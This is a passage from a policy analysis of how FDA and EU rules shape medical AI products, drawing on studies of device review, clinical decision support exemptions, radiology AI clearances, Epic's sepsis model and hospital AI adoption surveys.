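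In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. By then a 1996 Supreme Court decision had removed most of the legal protection, so the reform ended review without making lawsuits more likely. Serious events did not change. The number of new firms patenting nearly doubled within two years, compared with a statistically insignificant 13.7% rise in the two years after the 1990s reforms. Exemptions seem to attract more new firms when they do not increase liability.

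It would be risky to apply the safety results to AI. Rogers finds that serious events make up a growing share of reports when the FDA relaxes review early in a device's life. The estimated effect reaches zero when the device is about 30 years old for a move from Class III to II, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to I. These figures are rough, and the first rests on 25 device types. But diagnostic AI is much younger than either age, and many of its makers are start-ups, which lawsuits deter least.

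### Avoiding a rule that everyone understands

French labour law is a cleaner case of firms avoiding a rule, because there is almost no uncertainty about when it applies. Many obligations begin when a company reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold. Firms there also respond less to growing demand for their products, since expanding would take them over the threshold. The economists estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, almost entirely through fewer incremental improvements rather than fewer breakthroughs.

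This study measures burden and shows that firms will change their plans to stay outside a rule they understand. The French firms do this by staying small, though, rather than by changing what their product is for. The study is a good reason to expect AI companies to design products that fall just short of a clear boundary, but it doesn't measure how many do.

### What companies report

Researchers can use surveys to ask companies about their motives, which patents and approval times cannot reveal. Stern and Rogers both use cost figures from a 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend, in which 204 device companies, most of them at an early stage, reported their own FDA-related spending. The average reported delay from 510(k) review was about ten months. Companies that want lighter regulation have some reason to report high costs, and those that had already failed could not answer. Rogers also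 cites a 2019 survey by the consultancy Emergo, in which 56% of small device companies named funding as a central challenge.

Participants in *Stuck in translation*, a study of obstacles to responsible digital health, named both a lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major impediments. A project manager at a drug company blamed the "confusing regulatory landscape" and in-house compliance staff with little experience of digital products. Participants from drug and device companies said habitual caution kept large firms out of the field. In their accounts, uncertainty leads to delay. But these are opinions, and they don't show what a company would have built under clearer rules.

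*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* reviews how EU device rules affect medical software and finds that not knowing enough about the rules can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. Companies have to pay for the expertise they lack, so uncertainty can add to a start-up's costs, for example through consultants' fees.

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that evidence that the EU rules reduce innovation rested largely on such self-reports until 2026. It describes a new economic model in which a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a device under patent protection, because the patent's term runs from the day of filing. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU market by about 13%. This is an estimate of burden, and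 its size depends on the model's assumptions.

### Is uncertainty the bigger deterrent?

In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen rank uncertainty above regulation itself because studies of uncertainty have more consistent findings. They do not explain how they chose the studies, and some concern uncertainty about things other than regulation. One is about uncertainty over monetary policy, which can discourage investment even when the rules for a product stay the same.

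The medical device studies do not clearly support the commentary's ranking of unclear rules and costly ones. Stern found that missing guidance added months to a review, and Rogers found that a cheaper class of review more than doubled patenting. Review time and patenting are too different to compare, and Rogers's reform made the rules clearer as well as cheaper. Ranking the two causes would require measuring their effects on the same outcome in the same industry. The commentary's evidence does support the narrower claim that uncertainty discourages investment even when the immediate burden is modest.

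Their most relevant example of displacement comes from EU data protection law. After it took effect, some firms moved from radically new products to incremental ones, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may be part of the reason. These firms changed the kind of product they made, not just how much they spent. But the incremental products fell under the same law, and the firms also faced new compliance costs. A 61-country study they cite found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets.

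### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures displacement of AI. Stern's approval data end in 2007, and Rogers's main results concern established devices, few of which depend on software that learns from data. More importantly, the studies measure approval times, patents, entry and injuries within regulated categories. To measure displacement, a study would have to follow the same developers across a rule change and count what they release inside and outside those categories.

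Rogers's data show why that is difficult. Once the FDA moves a device type to Class I, most makers no longer have to submit anything, so the count of new products ends with the reform. Patent data continue after that, but many patents never become products. The same gap affects AI, because the FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised but not the software that never needed authorisation.

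## What FDA clearances show about where medical AI clusters

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices shows where developers have taken medical AI through review. According to the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA staff find devices mainly by searching the public summaries of authorised products for AI-related terms and by checking each product's classification. They can miss a device if its summary doesn't mention AI, and they add new devices only after the FDA has published the summaries. Updates are irregular, and the list didn't change from September 2024 until July 2025 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

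The FDA updated its list of AI medical devices on 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software company's guide, counts 1,614 entries in that version, of which 1,553 have a 510(k) number, 40 came through De Novo and 21 have premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. Each entry is one authorisation, so a company that gets clearance for a new version of its product appears twice.

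### Radiology's share

Two 2026 studies analysed the 1,430 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025. One is Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. The other, by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, is the subject of AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on a radiology news site. In both, 1,376 devices have 510(k) clearance, and the FDA's radiology panel handled 1,094, or 76.5%. Lee and Youn also divided the record into four periods:

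| Period | Devices | Radiology share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 35.7% | 0.181 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 62.1% | 0.427 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 85.5% | 0.738 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 77.5% | 0.612 |

The index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. Lee and Youn applied it to medical specialties by squaring each specialty's share of the devices and adding the squares. The index would be 1 if one specialty had every device and about 0.06 if all 17 had equal shares. In 2020–2022, radiology alone contributed 0.731 of the 0.738, so the index adds little information beyond radiology's share.

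The fall in radiology's share of authorisations after 2022 is statistically significant, but the number of radiology authorisations still rose, from 347 to 614 between the last two periods. Authorisations in all other specialties together rose faster, from 59 to 178. Among these, neurology grew most, from 6 devices to 45.

The panels also don't always show who uses the software. Lee and Youn note that emergency doctors or neurologists may be the main users of a tool that the FDA files under radiology. Golshani's team found no devices under a psychiatry or behavioural health panel, but the FDA files at least some behavioural software under neurology, including a computerised therapy for fibromyalgia that appears in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of its device centre.

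### From one decision to a crowded category

Much of the crowding follows from how De Novo decisions work. The maker asks the FDA to classify its new device and submits evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a classification for that kind of device, with special controls that later makers must satisfy. A second company can then file a 510(k) that names the first device as its predicate. It must show that its product has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective, without raising new kinds of safety questions. Once the FDA clears the second product, a third company can use either one as its predicate. Followers should therefore avoid much of the extra delay that Stern measured for pioneers.

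In 2018 the FDA permitted Viz.AI to sell Contact, triage software that looks for signs of a blocked blood vessel in the brain and alerts a specialist. The company submitted a clinical study and real-world evidence that the alerts could reach the specialist sooner. The FDA announced at the time that later triage software with the same imaging purpose could use the 510(k) route. In January 2020 it added the new device type to its regulations in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020).

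By June 2026, FDA's *TPLC* database of device records listed at least 65 clearances for this type of software, held by about 21 companies. Aidoc had 18 and Viz.AI had three. That fits the idea that companies gain by letting a competitor go first, although Aidoc may have more clearances just because it built software for more conditions.

Companies can use a new FDA device classification before the regulation is published. The FDA created a device type for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from scans, and the classification applied from February 2023. The order appeared only in June 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). For more than three years, a newcomer who checked only the published regulations would have missed this route, while an experienced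 company would have known to look through the FDA's individual decisions.

Each device type also limits what its products can do. Under the FDA's definition, triage software may flag a scan or move it up the queue, but it may not give the doctor any other information from its analysis of the image. A company whose algorithm can also outline a blockage must leave that feature out or seek clearance under another type. So even products that go through review can end up as narrow assistants because the available predicate allows only that.

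Having a predicate does not make clearance easy. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software. The petition sought to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The FDA replied that every device it had cleared under one product code over several years had first gone on hold, each time partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a similar authorised device. The holds alone cannot show whether the makers did not know what evidence the FDA would accept, which would be uncertainty about the route, or knew and hoped to get by with less, which would be a response to regulatory burden.

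The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice software errors. The FDA disagreed, noting that in breast screening a doctor often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the software has flagged a real cancer. The refusal may not be final, since the FDA lists a further Federal Register notice, from September 2026, on exempting radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software.

### Clear routes or plentiful images

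Lee and Youn attribute radiology's lead mainly to data. Radiology adopted a common digital format for scans in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before other specialties had anything similar, and interpreting a scan is a well-defined task with an answer that researchers can check. They suggest that newer growth has the same cause, since pathology departments have been digitising their slides and researchers have assembled large collections of annotated colonoscopy video. These explanations are plausible, but the study counted authorisations and did not measure the supply of data.

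The order of events partly supports the data explanation. Viz.AI built software for brain scans before there was a device type for triage software, so a clear route can't be why it chose scans. But radiology had older regulatory routes as well as images. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the most common product code among the 211 new entries in the July 2025 update was for automated image processing, with 58 clearances. That code belongs to the same category as the systems hospitals use to store and view scans, which existed long before deep learning. Lee and Youn likewise found that 465 of the 1,094 radiology devices were general software for processing or managing images. A developer who used AI to sharpen scans could often point to an older product that did so without AI.

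Eye care is a useful test of whether images and a regulatory route are enough to attract AI devices. Cameras produce many digital photographs of the retina, and in 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that detects diabetic eye disease in them. Yet by the end of 2025 the FDA had authorized only ten AI devices through its ophthalmic panel. Something else must have held the specialty back, perhaps market size or the way insurers pay.

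Radiology accounted for 93% of authorised AI devices from large, long-established manufacturers, compared with 72% of those from start-ups. Lee and Youn suggest that makers of imaging equipment add AI to strengthen the hardware they already sell. That would give them a reason to stay in radiology even if the regulatory route were no clearer there than elsewhere.

The best test would compare conditions that appear on the same images. One brain scan can show a stroke, a tumour or early signs of dementia, and hospitals store all of these scans in the same format. If clearances for one condition rose soon after the FDA created a device type for it, but clearances for conditions on the same scans that still had no predicate did not, the regulatory route would be the likely cause. Neither 2026 study makes this comparison. On present evidence, the supply of images probably explains why so many companies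 work in radiology, while predicates help determine which radiology products they bring to market.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

A company can often show equivalence to a predicate without testing whether patients do better. The FDA warns that the public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. An audit of 691 devices found gaps in how the summaries reported study design, sample size, randomised trials, patient outcomes and safety, according to IntuitionLabs.

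Because of these gaps, nobody can reliably calculate the share of devices tested in randomised trials, where chance decides which patients get the software's help. If a summary mentions no trial, the company may not have run one, or the summary may omit it. The audit does suggest that authorisation alone is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy software that spots polyps. Lee and Youn cite randomised trials in which it helped doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but those trials came after the technology's early development.

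The strength of the evidence the FDA requires affects displacement because it changes how much a company saves by avoiding review. If the FDA usually accepts a test on stored scans, avoiding review saves much less than it would if the FDA demanded a two-year trial. Patients would also lose less protection when a company moved to an exempt product. But the FDA's repeated holds on radiology software show that it examines these tests closely, and no outside examiner looks for the same weaknesses in exempt products.

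### The first reported clearance of a patient-facing language model

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no established device type of their own. In June 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company called the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients. Readers cannot check this claim against the FDA's list, because the FDA is still exploring ways to tag devices that use such models.

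The FDA reviewed UpDoc quickly. It received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the agency's public record, *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation written for devices that predict lung function.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a limited product, a prescription-only tool that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The clinician chooses the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software works out the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

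UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-management system. In the FDA's comparison, the two differ only in the insulins they support and in a plan for future changes. The entry for clinical studies reads "Not applicable". UpDoc instead submitted software documentation and tests in which patients and clinicians used the product to perform critical tasks. The summary does not mention a language model.

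The FDA also approved a plan for later changes. UpDoc can add Spanish or Mandarin, new ways of entering data, and features such as carbohydrate counting without filing again, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that works on medical software, reaches a similar reading in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, drawing on UpDoc's patent. In the patent, the language model runs the conversation while a clinical algorithm contains the dosing logic.

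UpDoc therefore opened a narrow route. A rival could use it as a predicate for another conversational tool that carries out a clinician's insulin plan. A company whose chatbot diagnosed illnesses or chose treatments could not, because the intended use would be different. It would probably have to go through De Novo, or premarket approval if the risk were high, with no earlier decision on a similar product to show what evidence would be enough. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments on a discussion paper about regulating generative AI devices. This uncertainty about the route gives a company a reason to confine the language model to conversation and leave the medical decision to older software or a clinician.

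### What the list leaves out

*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of the AI applications used in health care. Even if the number of clearances is rising, the number of unreviewed products could be rising faster. The FDA's list of cleared products also omits those it refused to clear and those that companies redesigned or abandoned before applying.

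Harrison.ai argued in its petition that manufacturers often cut down their products for the US market and seek clearance only for particular kinds of scan and narrowly defined tasks, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The petitioners wanted lighter regulation, so they had a reason to stress such cases, but researchers could check the claim by comparing the US and European instructions for software sold in both markets. Functions missing from the US version would give a first estimate of this kind of redesign, although some might be missing because of payment or demand.

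Hospitals could help track exempt software by publishing a yearly inventory of every AI tool they use, with its regulatory status and purpose. The inventories would show whether unreviewed tools were growing faster than reviewed ones, and whether they were taking over tasks that a reviewed product could do. The FDA could help account for refused and withdrawn applications by publishing how many applications it receives for each product type. It could also report how many companies ask for its advice but never apply.

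Abandoned products would be hardest to count, because a company has little reason to publicise a plan it gave up. Investors may have the best records, because start-ups show them documents describing what they plan to build when raising their first round of funding. A researcher with access to enough of these records could compare those plans with what each company eventually sold.

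## The exemption for clinical decision support software

The FDA's list leaves out exempt clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Congress created the exemption in 2016. The FDA interpreted it in draft guidance in 2019, stricter final guidance in September 2022 and looser guidance in January 2026. If what the FDA reviews influences what companies build, these changes should have had some detectable effect on products or hospitals.

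Companies wanted the exemption partly because they could not tell which software the FDA would regulate. Shah's 2017 law review note, *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, traces this uncertainty to the 1980s. The FDA announced in 1986 that it would treat some stand-alone medical software as a device, published a draft policy in 1989 and withdrew it in 2005 as impractical. After that it decided case by case. It later told developers that it would regulate high-risk decision support and leave low-risk products alone, without indicating which products belonged in each group.

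In the winter of 2015–16 the CDS Coalition, a group of developers, surveyed 48 companies about the effects of regulatory uncertainty. Fierce Healthcare's *Lack of FDA policy on CDS tools causing confusion, delays for developers* reports that 62% of the 39 companies that answered a question about delays had postponed work because of it, and that 36% of 41 said it had made raising money harder. Some had abandoned a product, but the article's figures for them, 20% and 13 people, do not match, since 13 would be a third of the 39. The survey is unusually direct evidence that uncertainty about the boundary affects medical software. But the coalition was campaigning for new rules, and the companies described products they had delayed or dropped but did not mention any they had sold instead.

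### The four criteria

The law firm Covington sets out the four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software falls outside device regulation only if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
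3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A hospital might use a program that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. The program reads a patient's electronic record, recalculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the score is high.

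Whether the program meets the first criterion depends on where its data come from. A nurse may enter a patient's temperature and blood pressure every few hours. Gonzalez and Newberger quote the FDA's current position that such separate readings generally do not form a pattern. A continuous stream from a bedside monitor does form one, so a version connected to the monitor would fail the criterion. Laboratory results pass because the program reads the reported number, not the raw signal inside the testing machine.

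The program meets the second criterion if it uses ordinary facts such as age, diagnoses and white blood cell counts. It would probably fail if it added an experimental genetic marker, because the FDA wants accepted sources to support the information's relevance.

The program would fail the third criterion if it sent its alert to the patient instead of a professional, or if it started antibiotics by itself. It would also fail if it announced that the patient has sepsis, because the FDA would consider that a specific diagnostic output rather than support for a decision. A risk score falls between a diagnosis and background information, and the FDA has changed its position on how to treat one.

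The fourth criterion is the hardest for a sepsis alert to meet because the nurse must be able to see why the score is high and have time to think about it. A list of the readings that raised the score would help explain it, but the FDA doubts that someone making an urgent decision can check a recommendation independently. An urgent sepsis alert is therefore a device under the current guidance, even if it meets the first two criteria.

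The program in the FDA's example that estimates heart risk from a blood test qualifies for the exemption more easily, because the doctor can see which factors matter and can take a week to think about them.

For language models, *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI errors, argues that the fourth criterion is close to impossible to meet. It points out that a model's written explanation is just more output, not a record of how the model reached its answer. A study that the model cites may not exist or may not support the claim, and a doctor would find out only by checking every reference. This is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof, but the criterion concerns the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor can check advice against a clinical guideline without knowing how the adviser found it. Covington notes that the FDA has not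 explained how it would apply the criteria to chatbots for clinicians, so their makers are uncertain where the exemption ends.

### The 2019 draft and Epic's sepsis model

The FDA published a first draft of its interpretation in 2017 and a revised one in September 2019. The revised draft sorted software into three groups: software that is not a device, low-risk devices that the agency would not oversee, and devices that it would oversee. Industry groups and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system, still asked for more clarity. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, describes the policy as permissive in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He writes that it exempted any tool that explained its recommendations, or that gave clinicians information without explicitly recommending a treatment.

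It is hard to say whether the drafts changed what companies built, because there is no register of exempt products. But unreviewed software could spread widely. In those years, Epic Systems, the leading US maker of electronic health records, offered its customers a sepsis prediction model that the FDA had not reviewed, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and missed 44, and it also raised alerts in about 159 stays without sepsis, so clinicians would have had to investigate roughly eight alerts to find one case. The Michigan team found a 63% chance that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, compared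 with the 76 to 83% Epic had reported. Guessing would give 50%.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the original model's predictions were little better than chance when made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so some of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from their judgment.

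This history is evidence that a weak product can reach a very large number of patients without review, but it does not show displacement, because nothing suggests that Epic had planned a reviewed version and given it up. The FDA might not have caught the problem either, since many cleared devices also have little published evidence. Outside researchers found the fault, but only because their hospital used the model and held the patients' records.

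### The 2022 guidance

In September 2022 the FDA finalised a much narrower interpretation of the exemption. Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, reports that the agency feared automation bias, where clinicians accept software's output without enough checking, even if its maker did not intend it to be the main source of a decision. The FDA now considered software a device if it supported urgent decisions, gave a risk score for a specific disease, or offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

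According to Epstein Becker Green's *Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA’s Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, software that detects possible sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician needed review under the new guidance. Some companies welcomed the clarity, but the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the document, arguing that it exceeded the agency's authority and would discourage innovation. McCarty (2023), in *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*, reports that the coalition followed up in June 2023 with an analysis suggesting that developers might have to reconsider machine-learning products already in development.

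The 2022 change helps test for displacement because it made the boundary stricter and, for some products, clearer. A company that had not known whether its sepsis alert was a device now had an answer. If uncertainty about the boundary had kept such companies away from the FDA, some of them should then have applied. In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Prenosis for Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. But Prenosis had started work years before the guidance, so its application is weak evidence about the guidance's effect.

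### What hospitals did after 2022

Hospital surveys offer a better view. The widely quoted figure that about 65% of US hospitals use predictive AI comes from a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. A summary from the University of Minnesota, whose researchers led the study, adds that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The university's School of Public Health reports that 92% of hospitals with predictive models used them to predict how inpatients' health would develop.

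*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025), a federal report drawing on the same survey series, found that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The share of these hospitals using it to predict inpatients' risks hardly changed. That category includes sepsis models, so hospitals kept using the kind of software that the FDA had just declared a device.

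The surveys cannot show whether growth would have been faster without the guidance, and the first began in March 2023, six months after the change. The inpatient category also covers tools other than sepsis alerts, and some hospitals may have been using authorised products. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule forced many products off the market.

*Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Corso, Kim and colleagues, argues that hospitals know some of the decision support software they use falls under FDA oversight, but that ambiguous rules and light enforcement allow existing practice to continue. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it fits the survey and the earlier numerical example, in which a firm switched to the reviewed product only when the chance of enforcement rose above about 10%. A company that expects no enforcement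 can keep selling almost as easily under a strict rule as under a vague one.

Opioid risk scores are a possible case. NarxCare, which gives clinicians such a score, reached the market without premarket review. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, a 2026 article calling for more transparency, reports growing complaints from patients whom clinicians denied pain treatment because of their scores. The article also questions whether clinicians can review the basis of the score, as the exemption requires. The complaints do not show how often a score was wrong, or how often the clinician would have denied treatment without it.

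Hospital AI grew faster in uses that face little FDA scrutiny. Among hospitals using predictive AI, Chang and colleagues found that the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using it to recommend treatments rose only from 43% to 45%. These figures are consistent with displacement but are weak evidence for it. Almost every user already predicted inpatients' risks, so that use had little room to grow, while billing had plenty. Mistakes in appointments also do less harm than mistakes in prescriptions, so hospitals might adopt scheduling tools faster whatever the FDA requires.

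Data from 2025 are more mixed. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted between April and October of that year. It found that 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, a function that fails the first criterion and normally needs review. About as many used it for scheduling (53%) and billing (53%). The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support, so these products fit the displacement claim better than billing does. But drafting notes also suits language models unusually well, and companies might have built these products first under any rules.

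### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 document without first asking for public comment. The main changes are as follows:

| Feature of the software | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of a list | Device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Gives a risk score for a specific disease | Device | The FDA will not enforce the requirements for some scores |
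| Supports an urgent decision | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Uses information that clinicians do not normally discuss | Fails the second criterion | Can pass if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explains its method only in general terms | Probably not enough | May be enough |

Covington observes that under the list requirement, developers seemed to need to show several options even where good medical practice allowed only one. A company could have avoided regulation by adding worse alternatives to a correct recommendation. Under the new policy, software that meets the other criteria may suggest one specific FDA-approved drug for the doctor to consider.

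The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", and lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that it has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only suitable one. Two good doctors would often choose differently. The agency also did not specify how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. The 2026 guidance widened the exemption in practice but replaced some of the old uncertainty about its boundary with new uncertainty.

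Law firms disagree about how much the FDA relaxed its policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the agency moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, and they quote the new passage, which covers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. Their account is more convincing. Companies that hoped to sell urgent alerts without review gained very little.

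Companies gained more in documentation. The FDA now gives the example of software that reads a radiologist's written findings, summarises them and proposes a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to approve. The software may not analyse the scan. A company could follow this example by building a program that works from the radiologist's words and leaves the image to a person or a separate, cleared product. Patients would lose nothing if the radiologist's description were complete, but the program could not notice a tumour the radiologist missed.

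In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) predict that many generative tools will reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before. The two medical researchers published this forecast nine days after the change. The 2025 hospital survey closed three months before the guidance appeared, so it can serve only as a baseline. In it, 54% of hospitals used AI for clinical decision support and 41% used it to recommend treatments. A sharp rise in the next survey would be consistent with an effect of the guidance, though better models could also cause one.

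Products that companies already sell as regulated devices may provide clearer evidence of displacement. Arnold & Porter notes that the new policy could change the status of these products. If makers of cleared risk scores stop seeking clearance for new versions and sell them as exempt instead, that would be displacement in the strict sense, involving the same company and nearly the same product.

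### Features that companies left out

Gottlieb gives the most direct account of companies designing software to stay exempt. He writes that many makers of electronic record systems deliberately limited their software's features to avoid regulation that was "costly and uncertain". He fears they will now leave out AI that combines a patient's scans, notes and test results, because the FDA might then regulate the whole record system as a device.

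Gottlieb describes companies withholding useful functions rather than shifting AI to less scrutinized uses. In some cases the work even moved toward review. He explains that other developers built the analytical functions as separate medical devices, which the FDA could regulate and hospitals could connect to their records.

Gottlieb names no company or feature, and he is defending a policy from his own time in office. Hospital data also cast doubt on his claim. In 2024, 53% of hospitals that used models from their record-system maker used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of hospitals that used models only from other sources. Record-system makers evidently did not avoid treatment advice altogether, though they may still have held back their most ambitious tools.

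Gottlieb also cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than physicians, yet giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributes this partly to the chatbot being separate from the record system. The study did not test an integrated version, so it cannot show how much patients lose when companies leave out that integration.

Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes regulatory pressure on developers' choice of data. His statement to the US House of Representatives, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (Obermeyer, 2025), objects that the FDA must regulate an AI system that uses ECG waveforms, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. His team trained a system to predict sudden cardiac death from ECGs. It could help doctors decide who needs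 an implanted defibrillator, which can cost up to $50,000 per patient and never fires in two-thirds of cases. An exempt version could not use the waveform, which is the system's only input.

When Obermeyer testified in December 2025, the contrast between blood tests and ECGs was less sharp than he suggested. Laboratory results met the first criterion, but a risk score for a specific disease still failed the third under the 2022 guidance. A month later the FDA stopped enforcing the rules for some of these scores, which brought practice closer to his description. The incentive to choose blood tests over ECGs is therefore probably stronger now than when he testified.

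Obermeyer estimates that clearance requires nearly $1 million for consultants and regulatory experts and takes months or even years. The 2010 industry survey reported a much higher average of $24 million for moderate-risk devices, but it counted all FDA-related spending and mostly covered other kinds of product. A cost of $1 million may barely affect a large software company such as Epic but stop a university team. Obermeyer's laboratory would have to found a company to raise the money. The obstacle for such a team is regulatory burden rather than uncertainty, because the team knows that an ECG program needs review.

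### Europe's rule without the exemption

The EU has no similar exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. All such software needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Both the urgent sepsis alert and the slower heart-risk program would need this approval.

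Vrijlandt, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective*, show how developers can still fall outside the rule. They describe NeoPInS, a method for deciding when doctors can safely stop giving antibiotics to newborns with suspected sepsis. As a smartphone app it needs certification, but a hospital can use a printed flowchart that gives the same medical advice without any. The developers did discontinue the app, although Vrijlandt and colleagues attribute this to its inconvenient login. Using paper avoids certification only for simple methods, since nobody can work through a machine-learning model by hand.

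They also warn that certification does not confirm a tool's scientific validity, because the regulation does not specify what level of evidence a developer needs. Rule 11 may therefore protect European patients less than its breadth suggests. A transition period also lets hospitals keep using uncertified tools until 2028, so the rule has not yet had its full effect.

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* gives a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices. With the 10% discount rate from the earlier example, a wait that long reduces a product's value by roughly 15%, before fees. Manufacturers report in surveys that they have moved first approvals and launches out of the EU. This is a shift between countries, and the product may still go through FDA review in the United States. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation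 EU 2017/745*, warns that small firms may instead present their software as a wellness product.

From February 2027, notified bodies must complete each phase of an assessment within a maximum time and publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. The limits should make certification both faster and more predictable, so researchers will not be able to attribute any increase in applications to lower uncertainty alone. The published times would let companies compare notified bodies before applying.

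In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a German system that answers clinicians' questions using a curated collection of medical documents, was certified in Europe as a class IIb device. Its maker presented this as a first for decision support based on a large language model. An American company with a similar product could try to argue that it meets the four Cures Act criteria. That option did not exist in Europe, where at least one developer chose review over abandoning the product. Nobody knows how many others gave up or confined their models to paperwork. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the same model may face only transparency duties in administrative work but become a regulated device when it gives advice about a particular patient.

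### A wider exemption or public disclosure

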